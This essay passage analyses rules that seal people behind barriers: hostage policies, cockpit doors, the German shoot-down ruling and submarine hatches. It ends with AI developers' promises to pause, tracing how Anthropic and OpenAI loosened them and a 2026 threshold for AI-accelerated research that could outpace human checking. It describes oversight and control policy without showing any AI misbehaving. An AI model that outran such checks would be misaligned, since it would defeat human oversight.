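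During all three crises, officials refused to let any prisoner go free or escape prosecution, but they made many smaller concessions. The number of hostages who died depended more on whether the authorities attacked or waited than on what they refused or conceded. Three cases can't establish that waiting is always safer, and the circumstances also differed. At Lewis the police faced two men in a tower, while at Attica they faced a crowded yard.

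### When refusing concessions saves lives

In any one hostage-taking, making concessions will often save more lives than refusing, but refusing may lead to fewer hostage-takings. Suppose a prison system that makes concessions has four hostage-takings a decade, with an average of 0.5 deaths each, while a system that refuses has only one, with an average of 1.5 deaths. The system that refuses has fewer deaths per decade, 1.5 rather than 2, even though each hostage-taking is three times as deadly.

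For the same reason, a refusal policy saves more lives than making concessions only if it prevents more than two-thirds of hostage-takings. If it prevents only half, the system has two hostage-takings a decade and loses three lives, which is more than it would lose by making concessions.

Prisoners respond to what they expect officials to do, and their expectations may be wrong. This gives four possible results:

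| What prisoners expect | Deaths per decade if officials refuse | Deaths per decade if officials concede |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (one hostage-taking) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Concessions (four hostage-takings) | 6 | 2 |

The lowest figure, 0.5, comes from a bluff in which officials promise to refuse and then give in. The bluff can't last if prisoners find out. The highest figure comes from officials refusing when prisoners don't believe they will. Arizona ran that risk in 2004, when its written policy ruled out negotiation but the news showed officials negotiating for 15 days.

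Given these numbers, even a sincere official might break the rule. Conceding in the current crisis saves one life on average. If prisoners then expect concessions and officials keep making them, the system loses an extra half a life per decade. That loss would take 20 years to cancel out the life saved, and the official will probably have retired by then.

### Whether refusal deters anyone

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, argue that a refusal policy stops hostage-taking only if hostage-takers believe the pledge completely and have nothing to gain except the concessions they demand. Prisoners may not meet either condition. Some of the Lucasville rioters said later that they had never expected to take over a whole cell block, so they are unlikely to have planned on a settlement. At Lewis, the two men took the tower after their escape went wrong. A prisoner already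 serving a life sentence also has little to fear from prosecution.

Direct evidence from prisons is scarce because hostage-takings are rare and American prison systems generally refuse to release captors, which leaves little to compare. Researchers have more cases of political kidnapping to study.

*Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared groups of countries that made concessions more or less often, and estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. That is the best statistical evidence for deterrence, but the effect may not be large enough. Undoing an increase of that size would prevent 39% to 47% of kidnappings. In the prison example, four hostage-takings would fall to between 2.1 and 2.4, and at 1.5 deaths each the strict system would still lose more than 3 lives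 a decade.

Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017) reached a less favorable conclusion in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a study for the think tank New America. They found that 81% of European hostages held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 25% of Americans, whose government refuses to pay. They did not find that kidnappers took citizens of paying countries disproportionately often. In Syria in 2014, the Islamic State group released several French and Spanish hostages but beheaded Americans and Britons held with them.

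Both studies may put countries in the wrong group, because governments that pay ransoms usually deny it. Kidnappers also often take whichever foreigner they can reach, and may not know the victim's nationality until later. Brian Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s, concluded in a 2018 paper for the RAND Corporation that the evidence for deterrence was thin. Counting only hostages understates the case for refusing to pay, though, because ransom money, unlike food sent up to a prison tower, can buy weapons that kill other people.

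West Germany tried both conceding and refusing within two months. In February 1975, left-wing militants kidnapped Peter Lorenz, a candidate for mayor of West Berlin. The government flew five prisoners to Yemen, and the kidnappers released Lorenz unharmed. In April, members of the Red Army Faction, a related group, seized the West German embassy in Stockholm and demanded the release of 26 prisoners. The government refused, and the attackers killed two hostages. The concession seems to have encouraged the Stockholm attack, though the group had wanted its members out of prison long before. The refusal didn't end the attempts. In 1977 the group kidnapped the industrialist Hanns Martin Schleyer, the government refused again, and the kidnappers killed him.

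The evidence suggests that concessions encourage some kidnappings and that refusing them makes each kidnapping more deadly, but neither effect is known precisely enough to show which is larger. Narrow prison rules are easier to justify. Releasing a violent prisoner endangers the public directly, so the rule against it makes sense even if it deters nobody. Ignoring a captive warden's orders probably endangers hostages less than refusing to talk, because negotiators can still bargain for their release. Arizona's total ban on negotiation had neither advantage, and officials dropped it on the first morning.

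### The cockpit door

Before September 2001, airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers. Most hijackers wanted to be flown somewhere or to negotiate a deal, and most of their hostages survived. The September 11 hijackers seized four airliners, flew three into buildings, and killed nearly 3,000 people. The US government then gave airlines until April 2003 to fit cockpit doors that could withstand bullets and forced entry, and other countries followed. Airlines began training pilots to keep the door shut and land, whatever was happening to people in the cabin.

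This is a harsher instruction than Oklahoma's, because pilots may have to listen to an attacker killing someone a few feet away. But a simple calculation strongly supports it. Suppose attackers will kill five passengers unless the pilots open the door, and crashing the plane into a city would kill all 150 people aboard and 500 people on the ground. Opening the door leads to more deaths on average if there is more than a 0.8% chance that the attackers intend such a crash.

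The argument from equal risk works better here than for the stoker on the ship. With the door shut, each person aboard has a 5 in 150 chance, about 3.3%, of being one of the victims. Anyone who thinks the attackers would be more likely than that to crash the aircraft if they got in has a selfish reason to want the door closed. The instruction is public, so passengers can know about it before they board.

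A locked cockpit door stops an attacker who reaches it and may discourage others from trying. No hijacker has repeated the September 11 attacks, but the door may not be the only reason, because airports also search people more thoroughly and passengers are more likely to fight back. Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93, the fourth aircraft hijacked that day, fought back after learning what had happened to the others.

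### Germanwings flight 9525

On the Airbus A320, a crew member outside the cockpit can type an emergency code in case both pilots have passed out, and the door unlocks after a short delay. A pilot who is awake can cancel the request by moving a switch to "lock", which also disables the keypad for several minutes. This prevents a hijacker from getting in by forcing the code out of a flight attendant, much as prison rules take away a hostage's authority. The design assumes that the person in the cockpit is the one to trust.

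On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. At about 10:30 the captain, Patrick Sondenheimer, left the cockpit. Within a minute the copilot, Andreas Lubitz, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. Sondenheimer rang to come back in, called through the door, and tried to break it down, but Lubitz did not open it. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps at 10:41, killing all 150 people aboard.

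French investigators concluded that Lubitz had crashed the aircraft deliberately. He had a history of depression, and a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but neither he nor his doctors told the airline. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, he had briefly selected the same low altitude while alone in the cockpit, apparently as a rehearsal.

There had been warnings that this could happen. In November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his copilot and flew the plane into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. Three months later an Ethiopian copilot locked out the captain and flew to Geneva to ask for asylum, and nobody was hurt.

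A barrier that cannot be opened also protects anyone dangerous who gets behind it, as the tower at Lewis protected Wassenaar and Coy. But a locked cockpit door can protect passengers from a pilot. In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight began behaving irrationally and left the cockpit. The copilot locked him out, passengers held him down, and the aircraft landed safely in Texas. If the captain had been able to override the lock, he could have gone back in.

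The crashes in Namibia and France killed 183 people, about a sixteenth as many as the September 11 attacks. The lock could therefore contribute to several such crashes for every attack on that scale it prevented and still save lives. Nobody knows whether it has prevented any, because a hijacker deterred by the door would have no reason to say so.

### The rise and relaxation of the two-person rule

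Regulators kept the door's design and tried to prevent a pilot from being alone behind it. Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times. American airlines already did this. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant went in and could open the door if the remaining pilot collapsed or refused to. Many European airlines adopted the rule within days.

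In 2016 the agency let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. Germanwings and its parent company, Lufthansa, dropped the rule the next year. They argued that it had not made flying safer, because swapping people in and out kept the door open longer and gave an attacker in the cabin a better chance of getting in. Pilots' representatives had also objected that airlines screen flight attendants less thoroughly than pilots.

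These are sensible arguments, but the airlines could have made all of them in March 2015. The regulators adopted the rule while the crash was in the news and relaxed it when its everyday drawbacks were easier to notice. That sequence doesn't show whether the mistake was adopting the rule or relaxing it. A flight attendant in the cockpit might have opened the door for Sondenheimer, or Lubitz might have attacked the flight attendant.

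### The German judgment of 2006

If hijackers do get into the cockpit, the remaining way to protect people on the ground is to shoot the aircraft down. In 2005, Germany passed a law that let the defense minister order the air force to fire on an aircraft if someone intended to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. The law followed an incident in 2003, when a man stole a motor glider and threatened to crash it into a skyscraper in Frankfurt.

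Several people who flew often, including the former interior minister Gerhart Baum, challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down on February 15, 2006. Under the constitution as the judges then read it, the armed forces could help the police in a disaster but could not use military weapons to do so. More importantly, the judges held that shooting down innocent passengers would violate the passengers' right to life and human dignity, because the state would be treating them as objects and using their deaths to save others.

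The government's defenders argued that the passengers were about to die anyway. The court replied that the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it is likely to last. It also doubted that a minister could be sure of the facts in the few minutes available. The passengers might still overpower the hijackers, or the hijackers might not intend to crash.

The court also considered the argument that anyone who boards an aircraft accepts the risk of being shot down if hijackers take it over, and dismissed it as an unrealistic fiction. This comes close to rejecting the argument from equal risk, at least when people have not actually agreed to the rule. Someone with an equal chance of being in the aircraft or in the building below might well vote for the law, but the court did not think that justified killing a person who had never voted for it.

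The judgment applies regardless of how many people are on the ground. It forbids firing on a hijacked aircraft with 100 passengers that is heading for a stadium of 50,000, even though the inequality from the first section strongly favors firing. Parliament cannot easily change this, because Germany's constitution does not permit any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity. The rule is therefore harder to reverse than any hostage policy.

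The ruling's scope is limited. The court said that shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, because they could save themselves by giving up the attack. It left open whether the state could ask more of people when an attack threatened the state's existence. In 2012 the court relaxed its position and allowed the armed forces to use military weapons within Germany in exceptional catastrophes, but it did not permit them to shoot down aircraft carrying innocent passengers.

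The judgment also concerns killing people, which differs from declining to rescue them. A pilot who keeps the door shut doesn't kill the passenger whom a hijacker is threatening. The same court had considered a refusal to rescue in October 1977, when Schleyer's family asked it to order the government to meet his kidnappers' demands. The court declined, writing that the state had a duty to protect Schleyer's life but also a duty to everyone else, and that if the constitution dictated one response to every kidnapping, terrorists could predict it. That argument counts against a fixed promise to refuse as well as a fixed promise to concede, whereas Schelling would have wanted the kidnappers to be certain of the answer.

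In 2006 the judges did not decide whether a criminal court should punish someone for giving or carrying out the order to fire. In September 2007 the defense minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give such an order anyway if there were no other way to protect the public. The head of an association of German fighter crews advised its members to refuse.

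## When the rules held and when they gave way

In 2007 a German defense minister promised to give an order that the head of a fighter crews' association advised its members to refuse. No minister has yet had to give that order, so we don't know whether crews would obey it. In each of the cases below, someone had to decide whether to follow the rule. The emergency rules at Boston University and the University of North Carolina are left out because no reported collapse has tested them.

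| Case | The rule | Rescue exemption | Who decided | Time to reconsider | Victims known by name | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1969–71 | Isolate the crew for 21 days | Yes, in writing | NASA and a federal committee | Three weeks | Yes | Nobody needed the exemption, but some exposed staff ran |
| Fort Detrick, 2004 | Isolate after possible exposure | Intensive care inside | Army institute | Three weeks | Yes | Scientist stayed and remained well |
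| West Point, 2014 | Nobody leaves | None, but an official got out | Liberia's president | Ten days | Mostly not | Government lifted the cordon early |
| American doctors in Congo, 2026 | No treatment at home | Care in Europe | White House | Weeks | Yes | Ban held, and both doctors lived |
| *Squalus*, 1939 | Shut the door in an emergency | None recorded | Sailor at the door | Seconds | Yes | He let five through, then shut it on 26 |
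| *K-3*, 1967 | Stay sealed in | With permission | Command post, probably | Minutes | Yes | Men opened a door and gas spread |
| *K-19*, 1972 | Stay sealed in | With permission | Command post | Three weeks | Yes | Twelve men lived behind a closed door |
| *Losharik*, 2019 | Not public | Unknown | Officers inside, officials say | Unknown | Yes | One civilian got out and 14 officers died |
| *Fitzgerald*, 2017 | Keep the exit open while people can use it | Yes, in practice | Two sailors | About a minute | Yes | 28 got out and seven died |
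| Cherry, November 13, 1909 | None beforehand | None | Mining company | Two days | Yes | Company covered the shaft over living men, then reopened it |
| Cherry, November 25, 1909 | None beforehand | None | Officials and company | Two months | Yes | They sealed both shafts, believing everyone dead |
| Pike River, 2010 | No sealing until "zero chance" of survival | Yes | Police | Five days | Yes | Mine stayed open until a second explosion |
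| Attica, 1971 | No bargaining before release | None | State officials | Four days | Yes | Officials bargained, refused amnesty, then attacked |
| Lucasville, 1993 | No release or amnesty | Smaller concessions | State officials | Eleven days | Yes | Refusal held, and one hostage died |
| Lewis, 2004 | No negotiation | None | State officials | 15 days | Yes | Officials negotiated, and both hostages lived |
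| Germanwings, 2015 | Pilot inside controls the lock | A code the pilot can cancel | Copilot | Ten minutes | Yes | Lock held, and 150 died |

At West Point, Cherry and Pike River, officials came up with the rule during the emergency, so those cases can't show whether a rule set in advance holds. They do show how people behave when they have to consider leaving others inside.

### Seven explanations and their exceptions

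The time people had to think may explain why the rule held on the *Squalus* and gave way at West Point, but it doesn't explain what happened at Lewis. Someone with only seconds to act, as on the *Squalus*, has little chance to think of reasons for an exception, and the door closed. The cordon at West Point ended after ten days. At Lewis, Arizona officials had the same time to think about both of their rules, yet they dropped their ban on negotiating on the first morning and refused to free the two prisoners for all 15 days.

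Sharing the danger may also help people keep such a rule. Lloyd Maness would have drowned if he had held the *Squalus* door open too long. But the White House kept its ban on bringing infected doctors home although nobody there was nursing Ebola patients, and that distance may even have made the ban easier to keep.

Belief in the hazard also seems to matter. Most scientists in the Houston laboratory thought the Moon was sterile, and some exposed staff ran from quarantine. Liberian officials did not doubt that Ebola was dangerous, yet they lifted the cordon 11 days before the maximum incubation period ended.

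We can hardly tell from the table whether rules fail when the decision-maker knows who the victims are, because someone could name the victims in almost every case. The clearest contrast is the opposite of what we might expect. Maness shut the door on a man at whose wedding he was about to be best man, while the cordon that failed held some 70,000 people, most of whom the officials had never met.

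Technicians in Houston fled even though they had signed a promise not to break out. Automatic extinguishers did not guarantee containment on *K-3* either. They worked without anyone's permission, but men then opened a door by hand and let the gas through.

Being far from the scene does not guarantee that an outside authority will stay firm. At Pike River, the people farthest from the mine were the most reluctant to seal it. Mines rescue staff wanted to start looking into sealing the day after the explosion, while police headquarters in Wellington held back for days.

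Some combination of these factors may still explain the results, but we can't tell which from 16 cases, because seven yes-or-no factors can combine in 128 ways and almost any explanation will fit. People may also keep a harsh rule more easily when they can help the victims in some other way. Officials at Lewis could send up food, and the American doctors went to good hospitals in Europe. But the cordon around West Point failed even though the Liberian government sent in rice and water.

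### Experiments on identified victims

The person who writes a ship's orders doesn't know who will be in the flooded compartment, but the officer at the door may. Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested something close to this difference in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. Earlier comparisons were hard to interpret because people who learn a victim's name or age may be responding to those details, so they varied only whether the victim had already been chosen.

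In their laboratory experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University decided how much of $10 to share with another student, who had just lost $10 by drawing a card. Some drew the loser's number before deciding, and the others drew it afterward. The students learned nothing about the person from the number and never found out who it was. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12. About 46% of those who drew first gave half or more, compared with 19% of the others. The share who gave nothing was similar in both groups.

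The researchers then paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each for an unrelated survey and handed them a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. The letter described four needy families. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get a new house, and in the other it would choose later. Neither version identified the family. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it had not. They were also more likely to give something (69.5% compared with 56.9%). Both differences only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

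Teaching people about this bias may not make them fairer. In field experiments reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who learned about it gave less to identified victims but no more to statistical ones. That is a bad result for a charity, but the same effect might be enough for an officer to keep a watertight door shut. The officer would feel less pull toward the four sailors inside, even without feeling any more for the hundred outside.

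Later research gives reason to doubt all of this. A meta-analysis of 41 results found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means identification accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The effect was most reliable in narrow conditions, such as a request for money with a photograph of a single poor child. When Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the experiments to allow for journals' preference for positive results, the estimated correlation fell to 0.002. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that they also repeated the 2007 work and found no identified-victim effect.

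A related finding also failed to replicate. In 2005 the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that identifying the victims of an illness made people more willing to pay for treatment, but only if the appeal was for one child rather than a group of eight. In a recent replication, 1,835 Americans, more than 15 times the original sample, said how much of an imagined $5 they would give. Names, ages and photographs made no detectable difference, whether there was one child or eight.

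These failures don't directly refute the 2003 result, because Kogut and Ritov's design added names and faces, whereas Small and Loewenstein changed only the timing of the choice. But the 2003 samples were small, and related studies have a poor enough record that the result needs a large replication before anyone relies on it.

Even a solid finding about charity would be weak evidence about sealing a door. An officer who opens the door risks other people's lives, whereas donors give up their own money, have no orders to follow, and can decline to give.

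Suppose we still treated the gifts as a measure of the weight w from the first section. In the laboratory, a victim already chosen would count about 1.6 times as much as one not yet chosen, and in Pittsburgh about 1.3 times as much. The officer in the ship example opens the door only if w is above 2.5, so at either weight the officer would keep it shut. But the urge to open a real door may be much stronger, because someone is knocking and may die within minutes. Neither the original experiments nor the failed replications included anything like that.

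### Whether people do what they say they would

Planners often have to rely on what people say they would do. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018), a study from Ghent University, compared such answers with behavior. Students saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, the machine would apparently give the five mice a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterward.

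Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button, compared with 34% of 83 others who only read about the choice, according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour* (2018). Students' earlier answers to ten imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did in front of the cages.

People facing the real choice were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five, which is the opposite of the weakness that planners fear. But giving a mouse a nonlethal shock is very different from leaving a sailor to drown, and the students had no personal attachment to the mice.

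In two later studies by Bostyn's group, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants could either let two people receive painful shocks or send the shock to a third person instead. To redirect the shock, a participant had to approach the third person, make eye contact and push a button attached to that person's shoulder, as Bostyn describes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. This time, hypothetical answers predicted behavior, but only moderately.

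Physical closeness to the potential victims made no significant difference. But Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, reports that people who feel physically closer to someone are less willing to sacrifice that person. So it is unclear how much moving the decision away from the door would help.

Participants in the shock studies faced the choice twice, and about a third chose differently the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. A containment rule that leaves the same people inside every time, like the stoker in the first section, may therefore be harder to apply again.

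Other evidence suggests that people's answers to dilemmas can help predict their choices years later. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, had 301 people decide whether an imaginary trolley would destroy other participants' real $1 bonuses. Their answers to life-and-death trolley problems four or five years earlier helped predict whether they would minimize the losses. But the stakes were small, and a captain could not tell which officer to trust from a statistical link across 301 people.

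Dickinson also found signs that people prefer not to pull the lever, even when pulling it would destroy fewer bonuses. Designers can use this preference by keeping a barrier normally closed, as airlines do with cockpit doors. On the *Squalus*, by contrast, the door was open during the dive, so someone had to shut it.

### The effect on the person who closes the barrier

Moral injury is the lasting distress a person feels after doing, failing to prevent, or witnessing something that violates their moral beliefs. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans, used the term more narrowly, for cases where someone in authority betrays what is right.

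Most of the evidence on psychological effects comes from soldiers. Among American veterans of Vietnam and Iraq, those who had killed in combat reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after researchers adjusted for how much fighting they had seen. This correlation doesn't establish that killing caused the symptoms, and killing an enemy differs from shutting a door on a friend. A comparable study of people who have closed a barrier on others would be hard to do because there are so few of them. Maness's time in hospital after the *Squalus* is one ambiguous case.

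The two definitions suggest different precautions. Under the broader one, an officer may suffer for years even after making the right decision, so planners should arrange long-term care beforehand. Under Shay's, it matters a great deal whether the people who wrote the order were honest about it.

A firm rule could also spare the officer some guilt, because someone else would have made the decision. Some participants in the shock studies seem to have wanted this. One preferred to leave the outcome to fate and explained, "I did not want to be responsible for who was the victim." But an officer who had no choice may feel used, and one who survived after opening the door and losing the ship would hardly be better off.

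### Whether people can consent to being left inside

The best argument that consent makes abandonment permissible is that a claim to rescue belongs to the person in danger, who can give it up. A sailor who accepts the ship's rule benefits because everyone else aboard accepts it too. If that sailor is later trapped behind the door and asks for an exception, the hundred people outside have already kept their side of the bargain by running the same risk. A patient can withdraw consent to surgery at any time, but the patient bears most of the consequences, whereas a sailor who withdrew consent would pass the danger to others.

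The best argument against treating the agreement as a justification is that nobody can know, while safe in port, what they are agreeing to. The person knocking on the door signed it, but now knows far more about what it means and has plainly changed their mind. Some philosophers also hold that a few rights are too important to give away, which is one reason courts will not enforce a contract to become a slave. On this view, the agreement can't make it right for the officer to shut the door, though it may explain why the officer did so.

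The experimenters at Ghent used mice in their first study partly because human victims would have had to volunteer, which would "distort a basic premise of the trolley dilemma". Their later studies used people who had agreed to the shocks, which makes those studies less faithful to the trolley dilemma but closer to the situation in a laboratory whose staff have accepted the containment rules.

Consent given for a wage is harder to judge. Its defenders can argue that adults routinely take dangerous jobs for pay, and that treating a firefighter's or a submariner's agreement as worthless would be patronizing. Some of these rules also bind the people in charge. In Oklahoma, a captured warden loses all authority, just as a captured guard does.

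Critics can reply that someone with rent to pay can't easily refuse, that the employer usually knows more about the danger, and that nobody can resign halfway through a watch. Conscripts on Soviet submarines had not even chosen the job. A reasonable test is how much staff would lose by refusing. Their agreement means a good deal if they could take a safer post at the same pay, and much less if they would lose their livelihood.

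Consent also covers only what people were told. The Houston technicians promised to stay in quarantine, but that promise did not cover NASA's rough plan to bury "the entire facility and everyone inside it" (Degroot, quoted in CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms*).

### Rules that planners expect to break

A planner may announce that a barrier will stay closed while privately expecting someone to open it. Whether this is deceptive depends partly on the planner's intent. A smoker who vows to quit, knowing the odds are poor, isn't lying, and neither is an official who means to enforce a rule but doubts that everyone will obey it. A planner defending a hostage policy can also argue that admitting the doubt would encourage kidnappers and lead to more deaths.

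The announcement is arguably a deception, because other people rely on it. If officials think there is a 70% chance that the barrier will open, but tell the neighbors it will stay shut, the neighbors will not move away, stock up on medicine or demand a better barrier. Officials have chosen a risk for them and hidden it. This argument is strongest for viruses and fires, because they cannot be deterred by officials hiding their doubts.

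NASA's conduct before Apollo 11 comes close to this. Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck* that Degroot found officials knew their quarantine would probably not keep the Earth safe from a dangerous lunar organism, and oversold it anyway. In NASA's defense, the scientists who met in 1964 thought that even a leaky quarantine could slow an organism's escape while researchers looked for a countermeasure. That was a good reason to build the laboratory, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the laboratory could protect the planet. Scoles also describes an explanation from Degroot's paper that makes the overselling seem less deliberate, which is that scientific projects tend to play down unlikely catastrophes and concentrate on smaller, likelier problems.

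Publishing the exceptions avoids most of this trouble. A rule such as "closed, except for a known injury" may frighten some people, but nobody who relies on it is misled about when the door will open.

### How little the record can show

Few of the cases tested a rule that plainly required leaving living people inside. The *Squalus* is the best documented, and the *Losharik* might be another if the government's account is true. The Apollo exemption, the Fort Detrick suite and most laboratory rules were never tested by a patient whose rescue would have endangered the public, so their records give no evidence of what people would have done.

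Even if a rule held in all three emergencies that tested it, that would be weak evidence that it is reliable. A rule that failed 63% of the time would still hold three times in a row about 5% of the time, so we could not confidently rule out a failure rate that high. To show with 95% confidence that people break a rule less than 10% of the time, we would need 29 tests without a failure.

The surviving records are also a biased sample. Suppose someone shuts the door in time on 50 of 100 sinking submarines. If 90% of those crews leave survivors to tell the story, but only 20% of the other crews do, we hear about 45 doors that closed and 10 that didn't. The success rate then looks like 82% instead of 50%.

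Other biases run the opposite way. A sailor who holds a door open too long and gets away with it, or a guard who quietly lets someone through a cordon, may never mention it. Historians and reporters also prefer dramatic cases, in which somebody died or disobeyed, to cases in which a door closed and nobody was inside.

Drills can fill only part of the gap. They show whether the door seals, how long it takes to shut, and whether the crew remembers the procedure. But the sailor who shuts it in a drill knows that everyone on the other side is safe, so a drill can't show whether that sailor would shut it if they would die.

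## AI companies' promises to stop

Several AI companies have promised to stop building or releasing models that become too dangerous. Keeping that promise could mean giving up billions of dollars, which a company can't rehearse, just as a drill can't show whether a sailor would shut a door on a friend. In November 2026 one of these companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. By then it had rewritten the policy so that meeting the threshold did not by itself require a halt.

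### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is an AI company's published statement of which model abilities trigger which safeguards, or a halt. The company usually promises not to train or release a model with a dangerous ability until certain safeguards are ready. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. A halt applies to the next model and leaves existing ones running, whereas an emergency shutdown switches off a system already in use.

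The people inside are the company's staff and investors, and users who would have benefited from the next model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. If a six-week halt delayed all further growth by six weeks, the next quarter's revenue would be about 16%, or nearly $4 billion, lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a high estimate, because customers would still pay for the existing models.

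Users could lose more than money, because a halt could delay research that saves lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI research would soon save a million lives a year, a six-week halt that delayed all of it would lead to about 115,000 preventable deaths. The halt would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 1 in 70,000.

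Those 115,000 people are statistical victims, whom nobody can identify. The pressure to break a promise to stop comes mainly from the company's own losses. On the ship, an officer who keeps the hatch shut loses nothing personally, but executives who halt lose money and market position at once to avoid a disaster that may be years away or may never come. This resembles the situation Strotz described, in which a person abandons a plan because a reward has come near.

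### Anthropic's wording, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

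In October 2024 Anthropic retained its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but widened the exemption. It could lower its own requirements if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, it decided that its third-level security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it activated that level for a new model. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of outside users. That may be right, but the timing of the change makes the rule hard to judge.

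The largest change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are the more demanding of the two, and Anthropic writes in the latest text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which Ulysses chose because he expected to want flexibility at the wrong moment.

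An appendix still contains a narrower promise to halt, which applies in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. Anthropic will then delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

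Neither promise applies if even one close rival is careless, or merely secretive. If three rivals are close behind, and there is an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each one's safeguards, the chance of getting it for all three is only about 34%. Outside these two situations, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", an assurance it added in April 2026.

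### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under that version, the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could keep developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision requires safeguards before release for models with "high" abilities, and also during development for those with "critical" ones. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

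These clauses resemble rescue exemptions because they let a company open the barrier to avoid the loss from keeping it closed. But both companies justify them by citing the behavior of rivals rather than the suffering of the people inside. In the first section's terms, they claim that p, the extra risk from opening the barrier, is small because the hazard is already out. The Apollo quarantine's medical exemption could be defended in the same odd way, because the quarantine already leaked.

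### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI that speeds up AI development, which could let models improve faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration" in progress.

Dramatic acceleration means progress at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Progress compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring a year's gain. If computing power and better methods normally make models 9 times stronger in a year by a combined measure, doubling the rate would make them 81 times stronger. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will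 lead to even greater acceleration.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger, partly because a survey of model use provided little evidence. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

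| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that research is accelerating "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | In its filing to sell shares, known as an S-1, Anthropic warns that it may notice an acceleration only afterward |
| November 2 | In an amended S-1, it admits that this has already happened and says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its estimate that progress has roughly doubled |
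| November 9 | Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold |
| November 10 | In a second amendment, it says it has met the threshold |
| November 30 | Amodei announces two delays |

The statements of November 9 and 10 are compatible because, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The company explained that it was relying on forecasts for future models and the overall pace of its research, not on behavior it had seen in its current models.

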